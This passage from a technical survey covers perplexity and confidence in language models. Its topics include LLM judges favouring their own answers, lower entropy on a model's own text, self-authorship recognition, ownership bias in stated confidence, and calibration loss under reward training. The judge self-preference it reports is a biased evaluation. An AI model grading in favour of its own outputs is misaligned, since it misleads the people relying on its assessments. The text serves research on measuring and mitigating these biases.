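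The programming result counts against perplexity being the whole explanation, but perplexity may still explain part of the effect. A quarter of all answers is a broad group, and the judge's own answers may still have had lower perplexity than the others in it. Without matching, the nine judges' individual ratios on programming average about 1.8. That is higher than 1.48, which is consistent with perplexity explaining some of the effect, though the two figures may not be comparable because the researchers may have combined the judges differently. On HealthBench the same average is about 1.0, so there was little overall favouritism to explain.

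On programming problems, leniency varied much more clearly with whether judges recognized the code as their own. They were lenient towards failed code that they recognized, but when they did not recognize their own code, they were stricter with it than with other models' code. The difference was smaller on HealthBench, and on IFEval the confidence intervals overlapped. Recognition and perplexity may not be fully separate explanations, since a judge might identify its own writing partly because it finds the text predictable. The ratio also varied with length. In an analysis of programming problems that also included GPT-5 and two Claude models, it was 0.90 for the shortest quarter of the judges' own answers and 5.32 for the longest.

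*Fairness or Fluency?* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) examines a related bias, that judges often prefer an answer in English to one in another language. Low perplexity might explain this, since models see far more English in training. The researchers used multiple-choice questions professionally translated into 14 languages. To reduce the effect of phrasing, they put both answers in the judge's usual style and calculated perplexity only over the words that differed.

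For a judge called M-Prometheus-14B, the difference in perplexity had a correlation of only about −0.3 to −0.4 with the judge's preference, which accounts for roughly 9% to 16% of the variation. Adding the answers' languages to the statistical model explained significantly more, especially for languages with little training data, such as Yoruba. Zhou and colleagues warn that errors in their perplexity figures could make perplexity's role look smaller than it is.

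None of these studies changed an answer's perplexity while keeping everything else the same, so they cannot show how much perplexity itself influences a judge. Most plausibly, many judges prefer predictable text, and this explains part of their self-preference. The preference probably matters most when two answers are about equally good and the judge has to choose on style. Wataoka and colleagues noticed that GPT-4's disagreements with people often concerned style rather than clear factual errors, and Pombal and colleagues found that self-preference was much stronger when judges compared two answers than when they checked each answer against criteria.

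This makes a model judge a poor test of whether low-perplexity text is good, because the judge may reward low perplexity itself. Wataoka and colleagues suggest using several judges and giving a judge less weight when the answer has low perplexity for it. Pombal and colleagues tested a simple majority vote among five judges from different companies. On programming problems, the vote reduced the ratio for GPT-5's answers from about 20 to 4.2, a large improvement that still leaves a substantial bias.

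## Perplexity in a model's own conversations

In a conversation, each reply depends on earlier turns, some of which the model wrote itself. Researchers have to decide which turns to score and how to combine the scores. The resulting perplexity also varies with the role the model is playing and with who wrote the preceding text.

### Scoring a dialogue

A chat program gives the model the whole conversation as one text, with markers that show whether each turn belongs to the user or the assistant. The model can assign a probability to every token in this text, including the user's words. Self-perplexity should count only the turns the model generated, with the user's turns serving as context.

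Turns also differ in length. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (Kang, Wright and colleagues, 2026) pools all the tokens it scores, as if the turns were one text, so long turns dominate the result. Averaging within each turn first would give a short turn as much weight as a long one. Suppose an assistant writes a 10-token turn with an average negative log-probability of 1.0 and a 190-token turn with an average of 0.1, and the user writes 40 tokens with an average of 3.0.

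| Turns counted | Method | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant only | Pool all tokens | 1.16 |
| Assistant only | Average the two turns' log-probability scores, then take the exponential | 1.73 |
| Assistant only | Calculate each turn's perplexity, then average | 1.91 |
| Assistant and user | Pool all tokens | 1.86 |

The token probabilities are the same in every row, so a perplexity for "the conversation" means little without the method.

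Perplexity depends just as much on the context in which a reply is scored. In *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona*, G. (2026) asked Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct what it thinks about when it looks at the stars. A system prompt, which is an instruction placed before the conversation, gave the model the role of a noir detective, a pirate captain or a drill sergeant. G. then scored each reply twice, once after the original system prompt and once after a generic one about being a helpful assistant. Over the first 20 tokens, the average negative log-probability was two to three times as high with the generic prompt. The gap narrowed later in the reply, presumably because the earlier tokens had made the character clear by then.

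Small formatting errors can also distort the score. With either prompt, the first token of these replies had a negative log-probability of 15 to 22. A uniform distribution over Llama's roughly 128,000 tokens would give only 11.8, so G.'s explanation, that a reply can begin in many ways, is not enough. The formatting probably differed between writing and scoring. A single token at 20 adds 0.25 to the average of an 80-token reply, which multiplies its perplexity by about 1.28. In a five-token reply, it would multiply perplexity by about 55.

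### Lower entropy in the assistant's turns

*From Simulation to Enaction* (G. and Lindsey, May 2026) is the most detailed study of how role and authorship affect a model's predictions. It measures entropy instead of perplexity, and the two can differ when a model reads text that it did not write.

Five post-trained models each held conversations with a small Qwen model that played the user, starting from 30 open-ended topics. All five had much lower entropy on their own turns than on the user's. For Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, the median entropy per token was 0.02 on its own chat replies and 1.74 on ordinary web text. An entropy of 1.74 is equivalent to an even choice among 5.7 tokens, while at 0.02 a single token has nearly all the probability.

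These comparisons change several things at once, since the web text had a different author and subject and no chat formatting. G. and Lindsey therefore had Llama and four other large post-trained models answer the same 20 prompts. They then gave Llama all the answers in three formats: as an assistant's turn, a user's turn, and plain text. Llama's entropy was lowest on its own answers in every format, and the gap was largest in the assistant's turn. The assistant format also lowered entropy on other models' text, so authorship and role each had an effect.

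To check whether Llama's answers were simply easier to predict than the others, G. and Lindsey had each of the five models read every model's answers. Each model had its lowest entropy on its own answers. If one model's writing had been easier for all five, they would all have had their lowest entropy on that model's text.

Authorship had almost no effect in models with about 2 billion parameters, but the effect reached 0.1 to 0.4 nats in those with about 70 billion. (A nat is the unit of entropy when using natural logarithms.) If the logarithm of perplexity changed by the same amount, perplexity would be about 10% to 50% higher on another model's text.

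Post-training seems to cause the advantage for a model's own text. The base version of Llama had nearly the same entropy on all the answers. The researchers also tested another model, OLMo-3 32B, at each stage of training on text it had written at that stage. The base model showed no advantage for its own text. After instruction tuning, the advantage appeared only in the assistant's turn, and after preference training it appeared in all three formats.

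### How predictable text feeds on itself

G. and Lindsey trace part of the effect to how a model reacts to the latest token. They took a fixed context, added one token, and measured how the entropy of the next prediction changed. The results roughly fitted a straight line:

(H′ − H) / H ≈ a × (S − H) / H + β

H is the entropy before the token, H′ is the entropy after it, and S is the token's negative log-probability, or surprise. A token that is more surprising than expected tends to raise the entropy of the next prediction, and an unsurprising one tends to lower it. If the token is exactly as surprising as expected, S equals H and only β remains. On web text, β was close to zero for both the base and post-trained models. With chat formatting, β was strongly negative, so entropy fell even after a token that was as surprising as expected.

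All the chat measurements came from the first token of a reply, which may exaggerate this difference. The start of a reply is often more open than what follows, so entropy might fall there for reasons mostly unrelated to the assistant role. But when the researchers directly pushed the model's internal activity towards the pattern associated with surprising tokens, the output entropy rose, which suggests that surprise contributes to higher entropy and isn't just correlated with it.

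A program that mostly picks likely tokens creates a feedback loop. The text contains few surprises, so the next predictions become narrower and the text becomes even more predictable. G. and Lindsey saw this even in the base version of Llama. Its entropy fell over a passage at low temperatures, stayed roughly level at a temperature of 1, and rose at a high temperature.

Post-trained models also settle on a topic early. When asked to think of a food or a sport and explain why it was interesting, the post-trained Llama chose the same topic far more often across 50 attempts than the base model did. When the researchers started its reply with words that introduced a different topic, the entropy of the rest went up. A reply about the model's usual topic can have low perplexity even though the question has no right answer.

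### Recognizing familiar writing

If models have lower entropy on their own text, they might also be able to recognize it. Ackerman and Panickssery reported in *Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8b-Instruct* (2025) that Llama3-8b-Instruct, a small post-trained model, could reliably distinguish its own writing from human writing, while its base version could not. According to G. and Lindsey, that study also found that perplexity poorly predicted the model's answers about authorship.

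G.'s persona study examined the link in the much larger Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. The model wrote one-sentence summaries of 30 news articles in each of 22 personas, including a librarian, a pirate and Shakespeare. It then read the summaries as the ordinary Assistant, with no persona, and answered whether it or someone else had written each one. G. recorded the probability of the answer "Me" and compared it with an entropy gap:

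entropy gap = H(Assistant reading the persona's text) − H(persona reading its own text)

A large gap means the text was much harder for the Assistant to predict than for the persona that wrote it. The correlation between this gap and the probability of the answer "Me" was −0.81. In an initial test with ten personas, that probability was 0.89 for the librarian's summaries and 0.05 for the pirate's. The same model wrote both, so the answers depended on whether the text sounded like the Assistant.

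With only 22 personas, the 95% confidence interval for this correlation is about −0.59 to −0.92. The relationship also weakened when the model read text as a distinctive character, such as a dragon. Its answers then depended more on how its entropy compared with the Assistant's on the same text. G. takes this to mean that the Assistant is the model's standard point of comparison, but the evidence is correlational and comes from one model.

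Low entropy alone does not lead a model to claim authorship of a text. Llama had very low entropy on well-known passages it had memorized, such as the Declaration of Independence, but its probability of "Me" was near zero. A text can therefore be highly predictable to a model because the model wrote it, because the style is familiar, or because the model has seen the text many times.

Researchers still don't know how the model recognizes its writing. G. raised the probability of "Me" from about 0.05 to 0.99 by changing internal activity related to entropy on the text before the summary. Changing it on the summary alone didn't work. G. and Lindsey got a different result when they asked Llama whether researchers had written the start of its reply. They reversed its answer by altering stored information about the user's question, but the part of the alteration related to entropy and surprise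 had no effect by itself. The two tasks may depend on different mechanisms.

The main problem with using perplexity to measure confidence is that a low value can reflect a familiar style rather than confidence in the content. An assistant might assign a perplexity of 1.1 to a wrong date given in its usual style and 3 to the right date given in the style of a pirate. G. and Lindsey used 20 prompts, including "What is the meaning of life?" and "What is consciousness?", and did not check whether any of the answers were true. Llama's lower entropy on its own reply to such a question is little evidence that the reply is better than another model's.

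This does not invalidate the results on factual questions. If one model answers a thousand trivia questions in the same role and style, its voice is about equally familiar in right and wrong answers, so perplexity can still help separate them. Comparing perplexity between an assistant's turn and a user's, or between two personas, is much riskier because the familiarity of the voice can differ. This familiarity may also partly explain why model judges prefer their own text.

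### Confidence in answers presented as the model's own

The assistant role also affects the confidence that models report. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) showed models a question and an answer, and asked how likely the answer was to be right. They placed the same answer either in the assistant's turn, as if the model had given it, or in the user's turn.

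They tested six open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects, and later added GPT-5.2. They measured confidence with P(True), a stated percentage, and a seven-step scale from "very low" to "very high". The table shows how much higher average confidence was, on a scale from 0 to 1, when the answer appeared as the model's own.

| Model | P(True) | Stated percentage | Verbal scale |
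|---|---|---|---|
| Average of six open models | 0.158 | 0.181 | 0.268 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.076 | 0.112 | 0.222 |

The difference was positive for every model, but its size varied greatly. On the verbal scale, it was 0.461 for the 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 and 0.025 for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. The difference also appeared, though it was usually smaller, on mathematics problems, questions about common misconceptions, and MMLU questions without answer options.

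Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues call this an "ownership bias". They suggest that a model implicitly assumes it must have been confident in an answer, or it would have given a different one. Sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user, would instead have made models more confident in the user's answers.

On MMLU, however, the researchers inserted each of the four options in turn as the model's "own" answer, so at least three of the four were not the model's first choice. The experiment therefore shows the effect of placing an answer in the assistant's turn, not of having written it. The wording of the percentage prompt also differed, with "your answer" in one version and "the answer" in the other, which might account for part of the gap on that measure.

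Moving the answer from the assistant's turn to the user's improved calibration without retraining. It lowered ECE by an average of 0.098 for P(True) and 0.261 for the verbal scale. However, models were too confident in both cases, so lowering every score would also have reduced the error. Only one of the four options was right, but average confidence in the four added up to about 198% to 315% for answers in the assistant's turn and 135% to 243% for those in the user's, depending on the measure. The study does not report AUROC, so it is unclear whether the change also makes confidence better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

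Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues did not measure the perplexity of the answers. Their results fit G. and Lindsey's finding that entropy is lower in the assistant's turn, but no experiment has shown that the two effects have the same cause. We also don't know whether an answer's perplexity would be a better guide to its correctness if it were scored in the user's turn.

### Models talking to each other

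When models write all of a conversation after its opening, small habits can build up. Maiti, Nimmagadda and colleagues (2025), in *Convergence of Outputs When Two Large Language Models Interact*, had two base models, Mistral Nemo and Llama 2 13B, continue each other's latest output for 25 turns per model. The conversations began with 50 different sentences from sources such as novels, news articles and scientific papers.

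The researchers judged by inspection that 35 of the 50 conversations fell into repetition. One that began with train stations at night moved on to coffee shops, then became a list of local places the speaker liked to go: the grocery store, the pharmacy, the post office, the library. The models were fairly old, had no chat training, and wrote at most 50 tokens at a time at a fairly low temperature of 0.7, so the rate of repetition probably doesn't apply to current assistants.

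Post-trained models can settle into recurring patterns without repeating themselves word for word. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) had copies of the same model debate 20 controversial topics for 20 turns, with one copy in favour and the other against. They converted each response to an embedding and removed the part associated with the topic. The debates started in similar parts of the embedding space, but each model's conversations moved towards a region characteristic of that model. The same pattern appeared when both copies were neutral discussants instead of opponents.

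Ko and Geiping call these regions attractors, by analogy with the states a physical system tends to settle into. When they paired different models, some influenced their partners more than others did. Claude Haiku's partners shifted towards its patterns, such as commenting on the conversation itself, while GPT-4.1 nano changed easily. They analysed style and content, and a conversation with a characteristic style can still make progress.

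The best-known case is the "spiritual bliss" state that Anthropic described in 2025. In Ko and Geiping's summary, more than 90% of conversations between copies of Claude Opus 4 moved from philosophical exploration to mutual gratitude and then to symbolic communication with a very small vocabulary. One proposed explanation is that each copy slightly exaggerates the other's tendencies, and the exaggerations compound over the conversation.

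Text in such conversations can become more predictable even if the question under discussion remains unresolved. Suppose two copies of a model are debating whether a city should ban cars. One writes a 20-token sentence in favour, with an average negative log-probability of 1.0 per token. The copies then repeat the sentence nine times over the rest of the conversation. Because it is already in the context, the repetitions are easier to predict and average only 0.02 per token. The first sentence has a perplexity of 2.72, but all ten together have a perplexity of about 1.13, even though the copies have gained no evidence about the ban.

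Agreement can have the same effect without exact repetition. If each reply praises the last one and restates its main idea, the model can predict both the praise and the idea from the earlier replies. The perplexity of a late turn then mostly measures how predictable it is from those replies. Scoring the same turn with only the original question as context would help show how much the earlier replies lowered its perplexity.

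Nobody seems to have published turn-by-turn perplexity for these long self-conversations. Maiti and colleagues measured word overlap, coherence and distance between embeddings, while Ko and Geiping used embeddings and ratings of style and stance. Perplexity very probably falls once a conversation is stuck in a loop, since Holtzman and colleagues found that each repetition of a phrase made the next one more probable. In Tran's short question-and-answer exchanges, the confidence score based on perplexity often rose over successive turns, which also suggests that perplexity falls.

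Perplexity is much less certain to fall steadily in conversations that settle on a theme but keep changing their wording. In G. and Lindsey's base-model test, entropy stayed roughly level at a temperature of 1, so a model does not automatically become more predictable by reading its own output. A late turn full of unusual symbols might even have high perplexity at first, until the symbols form a pattern. This would be simple to measure for any model with accessible token probabilities.

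### When a model writes the user's turns

Developers also use models to play the user, for example to test a chatbot without recruiting people. Kang, Wright and colleagues examined how well this works using real conversations from five collections. They gave a model the conversation up to a person's turn and had it write that turn. They then used the same model to calculate the perplexity of the person's words and of the generated ones.

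The table shows results for three base models and their post-trained versions. Reddit contains discussions between people, while WildChat contains people's conversations with ChatGPT.

| Model | Reddit, human turns | Reddit, generated turns | WildChat, human turns | WildChat, generated turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, base | 13.2 | 19.3 | 4.3 | 8.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, post-trained | 23.2 | 6.9 | 5.3 | 9.5 |
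| Qwen2.5-14B, base | 12.9 | 16.5 | 3.8 | 7.4 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, post-trained | 32.2 | 2.8 | 5.9 | 2.5 |
| Qwen3-14B, base | 13.3 | 21.2 | 3.8 | 5.4 |
| Qwen3-14B, post-trained | 86.0 | 3.3 | 6.4 | 1.6 |

On Reddit, all three post-trained models had low perplexity on the user turns they generated and much higher perplexity on those written by real users. Qwen3-14B's perplexity was 3.3 on the generated turns and 26 times as high on the human ones. The model was very consistent about what a user would write, but it predicted real users badly. Someone who saw only the 3.3 might have thought it simulated them well.

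The pattern did not hold for every model. On WildChat, the post-trained Llama and a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model both had higher perplexity on their own turns than on human ones. The base models' generated turns on WildChat often had about twice the perplexity of the human turns, a larger gap than the researchers' description of "near-parity" suggests. Pooling may contribute to this, because if some people pasted in long, predictable passages, those turns would make up a large share of the human tokens and lower the average.

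The base models continued the transcript, while the post-trained ones received instructions to act as the user, so some of the difference in perplexity may come from the prompts. Still, the base models also did better on other measures in the study on Reddit, where their turns were more varied and closer to the human ones overall.

In one travel-planning task, the user had a private list of preferences, and the assistant opened by asking how the user was doing. The human user said they were fine and thanked the assistant. A base model in the user's role replied similarly, but a post-trained model said it was in town for the day and wanted recommendations for COVID-friendly places with outdoor seating.

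## How post-training changes the meaning of a low perplexity

Pretraining tends to make a model's probabilities better calibrated, at least on questions that resemble its training text. Training that rewards preferred or correct answers does not push the model towards calibration, and it often makes the model assign higher probabilities to its answers whether they are right or wrong. Low perplexity from an assistant is therefore usually weaker evidence of a correct answer than the same value from its base model.

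### Why pretraining favours calibration

Suppose a base model gives its favoured answer a probability of 0.7 on a certain kind of question, but that answer is right only 60% of the time. If each question has two possible one-token answers, the average negative log-probability of the right answer is:

−0.6 ln 0.7 − 0.4 ln 0.3 ≈ 0.696

Lowering the probability to 0.6 would reduce this to 0.673, its minimum. Pretraining minimizes this quantity, so it pushes the model towards 0.6, the calibrated value.

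Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, use the same percentages to argue that pretraining should not leave such "easy wins" unused. They prove that a model's confidence in the meaning of its answers is perfectly calibrated exactly when no such adjustment would reduce its loss. They do not prove that pretraining finds every adjustment, though it plausibly does when the adjustments are easy to learn. Before it starts writing, the model must also be able to predict how its answers will be distributed, because the adjustment begins with the first token.

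In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) give a simpler version. They multiply the probabilities of all strings above a threshold by a common factor, then rescale all probabilities to add up to 1. If the model is miscalibrated at that threshold, some factor other than 1 would lower its loss. This covers only one threshold, so the result is weaker than an ECE of zero. Both arguments are about predicting text, so neither rules out falsehoods the model has learned firmly.

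### Why rewards remove the pressure

Now suppose training gives the same model a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the model gives its favoured answer with probability c, its average reward is:

0.6c + 0.4(1 − c) = 0.4 + 0.2c

The reward rises from 0.52 when c is 0.6 to its maximum of 0.60 when c is 1, so the best strategy is to give the favoured answer every time. The model's perplexity is then 1, although 40% of its answers are still wrong and it has learned nothing new about the subject.

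*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) argues more generally that overconfidence is a structural consequence of rewarding whole responses for being correct. The reward is highest when the model puts all its probability on correct responses to the training questions. On unfamiliar questions, the model's probability can be just as concentrated on wrong responses.

Rewards based on preferences have a similar problem, since people may prefer an answer for reasons unrelated to whether it is right. Leng and colleagues, cited by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, found that reward models (which predict human preferences during training) often give higher scores to confident responses, whether or not they are correct. Right-or-wrong grading also discourages admitting ignorance, because "I don't know" scores 0 while a guess might score 1. Nine of the ten popular tests that Kalai and colleagues checked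 gave no credit for "I don't know".

### Base and post-trained models compared

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) contains the best-known early evidence that post-training can worsen calibration. Two plots compare GPT-4's accuracy on part of MMLU, a multiple-choice test, with the probabilities it gave to the options A to D. The points lay close to the diagonal that represents perfect calibration before post-training, and much further from it afterwards.

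Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues repeated this comparison with their six open models and the base version of each. They also tested the post-trained models without the chat format, to separate its effect from that of training. These are averages over the six pairs:

| Version | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 68.1% | 0.062 | 0.153 |
| Post-trained, plain prompt | 71.8% | 0.193 | 0.217 |
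| Post-trained, chat format | 72.9% | 0.220 | 0.232 |

Training caused most of the loss of calibration, and the chat format added a little more. Expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 0.06 to 0.42 for the smaller Gemma model, but only from 0.06 to 0.11 for the 70-billion-parameter Llama.

Nakkiran and colleagues found the same pattern for written answers in more than 650 tests. They sampled 50 answers to each question, grouped them by meaning, and used the largest group's share as the model's confidence. Base models that answered in a word or a sentence were nearly always well calibrated, even those with under a billion parameters. Many post-trained models were poorly calibrated, and typically overconfident. Base models became underconfident when they reasoned before answering mathematics problems. Their most common answer to the easier problems was almost always right, but it often made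 up only a modest share of the 50.

Post-training often damages calibration, but not always, and the type of training also matters. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of one Mistral model and found that instruction tuning alone, which uses the same loss as pretraining, did much less damage than adding a stage of preference training. *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?* (2025) reports mixed results on TriviaQA. A model trained only with reinforcement learning had an ECE 0.042 higher than its base version, while the ECE of another model, trained on example responses and then with reinforcement learning, improved from 0.146 to 0.12.

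### Entropy collapse

Developers often train reasoning models with group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model writes several responses to each problem, and a program checks their final answers. Each response's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, usually divided by the group's standard deviation. Training raises the probability of every token in responses with a positive advantage and lowers it in responses with a negative advantage.

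In *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025) used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 17,000 mathematics problems. Before training, the model generally gave correct responses a higher average log-probability per token than incorrect ones. Training raised both averages and narrowed the gap between them, so perplexity fell for both kinds of response and became less useful for telling them apart.

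The model's entropy also collapsed, from about 0.37 to 0.018 in one setup. By the entropy identity, this is like typical perplexity falling from 1.44 to 1.02.

To test whether the two changes were connected, Jin and colleagues added an entropy term to the training objective:

objective = GRPO objective + α × entropy

The entropy coefficient α rewards the model for keeping its predictions spread out when it is positive and for narrowing them when it is negative. Overconfidence, loss of separation and entropy collapse were all worst at α = −0.001, milder with no entropy term, and milder still at 0.001 and 0.002. Because the runs differed in the entropy term, this is better evidence of a causal link between entropy collapse and the other two problems than a correlation across unrelated models would be. But the researchers showed the effect by plotting log-probabilities for a single model, and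 did not report ECE or AUROC.

Jin and colleagues adjusted α during training to hold entropy near its original level. This did not reduce accuracy in mathematics, which averaged 45.4% across five tests, compared with 45.0% for ordinary GRPO. But it reduced accuracy on a programming test to 6.3%, compared with 12.4% for ordinary GRPO.

They trace the collapse to tokens with positive advantages. A probable token is sampled often, and when the response is right, training makes that token even more probable and the alternatives less so. Training only on tokens with zero or positive advantages gave an entropy of 0.015, while training only on those with zero or negative advantages gave 0.88. Average accuracy in mathematics was almost the same, at 42.3% and 42.7% respectively. These entropies correspond to perplexities of about 1.01 and 2.42, so two versions of one model can have very different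 perplexities but about the same accuracy.

In *Calibration-Aware Policy Optimization for Reasoning LLMs*, Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026) measured how often a right response had lower perplexity than a wrong response to the same question. During GRPO training, this frequency fell while accuracy rose steadily.

Wang and colleagues proved that GRPO effectively increases the average gap between the log-probabilities of right and wrong responses. This average can rise without more pairs being in the right order. For example, gaps of 0.5, −0.1 and −0.1 average 0.1, although two of the three pairs are in the wrong order. Three gaps of 0.05 have a lower average, but every pair is in the right order. GRPO is therefore not guaranteed to improve the ranking, though it doesn't necessarily make it worse. To address this, they replaced the average with a loss that puts the most weight on pairs in the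 wrong order. This improved the ranking by up to 15% for a 1.5-billion-parameter model, with accuracy similar to or better than with GRPO.

*Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025) attributes the problem to a narrower cause, GRPO's division by the standard deviation. In its experiments, models predicted the probability of chance outcomes. Ordinary GRPO made them extremely overconfident, but models trained without the division, or with either of two other algorithms, stayed well calibrated. The division can't be the whole explanation for perplexity, because Wang and colleagues left it out and the ranking still got worse.

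### Anchoring the model to its base version

If the base model is better calibrated, training could penalize the new model for moving too far from it. The usual penalty is the reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence, which averages ln(π/π₀) over the new model's predictions, where π and π₀ are the probabilities that the new model and the base model give a token. This penalty has no upper limit, so it can prevent the new model from learning a useful step to which the base model gave a very low probability.

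Li, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *CARE-RFT*, replace the base model's probability with a mixture:

ln( π / (απ + (1 − α)π₀) )

They set α to 0.8. If training raises a token's probability from 0.001 to 0.9, the ordinary term is ln 900, or about 6.8, while the new one is about 0.22 and can never exceed ln(1/0.8). The model can therefore become confident in a new step if the rewards consistently support it. But when training pushes a token far below its original probability, the pull back towards the base model remains strong.

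Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters on mathematics problems. They measured ECE on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, using the share of ten sampled answers that agreed as the measure of confidence. The table shows results for GRPO on the smaller model. The mathematics column shows the share of problems the model solved at least once in four attempts.

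| Training | Mathematics | TruthfulQA accuracy | TruthfulQA ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 0.410 | 0.489 | 0.102 |
| GRPO without a penalty | 0.610 | 0.350 | 0.210 |
| GRPO with the usual penalty | 0.510 | 0.480 | 0.125 |
| GRPO with CARE-RFT | 0.600 | 0.465 | 0.132 |

CARE-RFT kept nearly all of the improvement in mathematics and avoided most of the increase in ECE. For the larger model, ECE was 0.089 before training, 0.145 after GRPO without a penalty, and 0.086 with CARE-RFT.

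Token entropy followed a similar pattern. It fell sharply to almost zero without a penalty, stayed much higher with the usual penalty, and fell part of the way before levelling off with CARE-RFT. Li and colleagues consider this controlled fall the main reason for the better calibration, but another of their experiments shows that high entropy alone does not ensure good calibration. Training only on wrong responses, which kept entropy high for Jin and colleagues, gave an ECE of 0.242, worse than the 0.19 from training only on right ones, because the model had become unsure even of correct answers. This ECE is based on agreement between samples, so it does not show whether CARE-RFT makes perplexity a better guide to correctness.

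### What rescaling can repair

A developer could also leave training alone and correct the probabilities afterwards. The standard method, temperature scaling, divides the model's raw scores by a single number T before converting them to probabilities. The developer chooses T using questions with known answers. With two options, a probability p becomes:

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^(1/T))

A temperature T of 3 lowers a probability of 0.99 to 0.82. Fitting a temperature takes very little work and often improves calibration a lot. *Safety-Flag* (2026) tested general-purpose models that judged whether content was safe, and a single fitted temperature cut their ECE by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0. The models were so overconfident that the best temperatures ranged from 2.7 to 9.0.

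But if a wrong answer starts at 0.999 and a right one at 0.99, rescaling gives 0.91 and 0.82, so the wrong answer still looks more certain. Like the recalibration that Zollo and colleagues tried, rescaling can restore the level of confidence but not a ranking that training has damaged. In *Safety-Flag*, withholding the least confident decisions worked exactly as well after rescaling as before. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) found the same for the stated confidence of a model trained on rewards for correct answers.

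A low ECE after rescaling can therefore be misleading. In *Assessing and Mitigating Miscalibration in LLM-Based Social Science Measurement* (2026), a related method reduced the ECE of GPT-5 nano's stated confidence from 0.270 to 0.008 on one dataset. But the model's Brier score improved only from 0.320 to 0.233, barely better than the 0.25 it would get by always stating 50%.

With more than two options, rescaling by temperature can slightly change how questions rank by top probability. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) treats AUROC as unaffected on questions with four options, but this is strictly true only for two. Suppose one question's top option has a probability of 0.55 and the other three have 0.15 each, while a second question is split evenly between two options. At T = 2, the first question's top probability falls to 0.39 and the second's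 stays at 0.5, so their order reverses. The same can happen to long responses ranked by perplexity when a program rescales every token and recalculates. The new order isn't necessarily better, and adjusting only the temperature leaves little room to improve it.

A single temperature also cannot correct both overconfidence in one subject and underconfidence in another, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) points out. The developer has to choose the temperature again if the questions change.

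Better ranking requires information that the rescaled score lacks. More samples can provide it, and the base model might too. *Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) uses the base model to correct the post-trained model's confidence without changing either model's weights.

### Comparing perplexities between models

A perplexity threshold chosen for one version of a model may be useless for the next. Suppose a developer reviews every answer with a perplexity above 1.2. If the model's typical perplexity is 1.44, the developer will review many answers. If entropy collapse then lowers the typical perplexity to 1.02, almost every answer will pass without review, including most of the mistakes. The developer would need a new threshold and should also measure AUROC again, since how perplexity ranks the answers may have changed.

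Comparing different models adds the problem of tokens. Suppose two models each give a 1,200-byte answer a total negative log-probability of 300. One divides it into 300 tokens and has a perplexity of 2.72. The other uses 400 tokens and has a perplexity of 2.12, although both gave the answer exactly the same probability. *zip2zip* (2025) uses a standard correction:

perplexity per byte = perplexity^(1/bytes per token)

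Both models then have a value of 1.28. But Schaeffer and Koyejo (2026), in *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them*, show that even per-byte measures depend on the tokenizer. They compared two tokenizers, each with a vocabulary of 200,000, using untrained models that gave every token the same probability. The results differed by 0.88 bits per byte.

They also split the loss on a correct multiple-choice answer into one part for giving any of the listed options and another for choosing the right one. In trained models, changing the tokens mostly affected the first part, which has no effect on accuracy. Post-training that teaches a model the expected answer format could likewise lower perplexity without improving its choices.

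*Ask a Local* (2025) measures an answer's perplexity relative to the question's to put different models on a common scale. This removes some differences between models, but it is risky for assistants, whose entropy tends to be lower in their own turns than in the user's. A safer comparison would give the models the same questions, grade their answers, and check how often each model is right at a given perplexity.

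## Training a model on rewards for its own confidence

If a model's more confident answers are more often right than its less confident ones, a developer might improve the model by rewarding confidence, without checking any answers. The developer wouldn't need to collect correct answers for training, and the method could also work on tasks where nobody knows them.

Suppose a model answers 100 questions with two possible answers each, and always gives one answer a probability of 0.6 and the other 0.4. The more probable answer is right on 70 of the questions. If the model samples its answers, it gets 54 right on average. Training that moves all the probability to the more probable answer would raise this to 70, although the model would learn no new facts and would always get the other 30 wrong. If the more probable answer were right on only 40 questions, the same training would lower the average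 from 48 to 40.

### Self-certainty

Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, proposed a method called Intuitor. Its only reward is self-certainty, the score that Kang and colleagues had developed for choosing among several answers:

self-certainty = −(1 / (N × V)) × Σ Σ ln(V × p)

N is the number of tokens in the response and V is the vocabulary size. The sums run over every position in the response and every possible next token, and p is the probability the model assigns to that token at that position. A uniform distribution scores zero, and the score rises as the distribution moves away from uniform.

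Entropy gives more weight to probable tokens, but self-certainty weights every token in the vocabulary equally, so it depends heavily on how low a probability the model gives to unlikely tokens. The table compares two distributions over a four-word vocabulary, assuming the program picks the first word.

| Probabilities | Perplexity | Entropy | Self-certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 1.03 | 0.17 | 2.08 |
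| 0.97, 0.028, 0.001, 0.001 | 1.03 | 0.14 | 2.97 |

Qwen2.5 models have a vocabulary of about 150,000 tokens, nearly all of them implausible at any given point. It is not obvious why the probabilities of these tokens should help identify right answers, and the case for self-certainty is mainly empirical. On one set of mathematics problems, Kang and colleagues found that self-certainty was largely unrelated to the length of a response, unlike perplexity and their other measures. This matters more in training than in choosing among answers, because a model can easily learn to write longer responses if they earn higher rewards.

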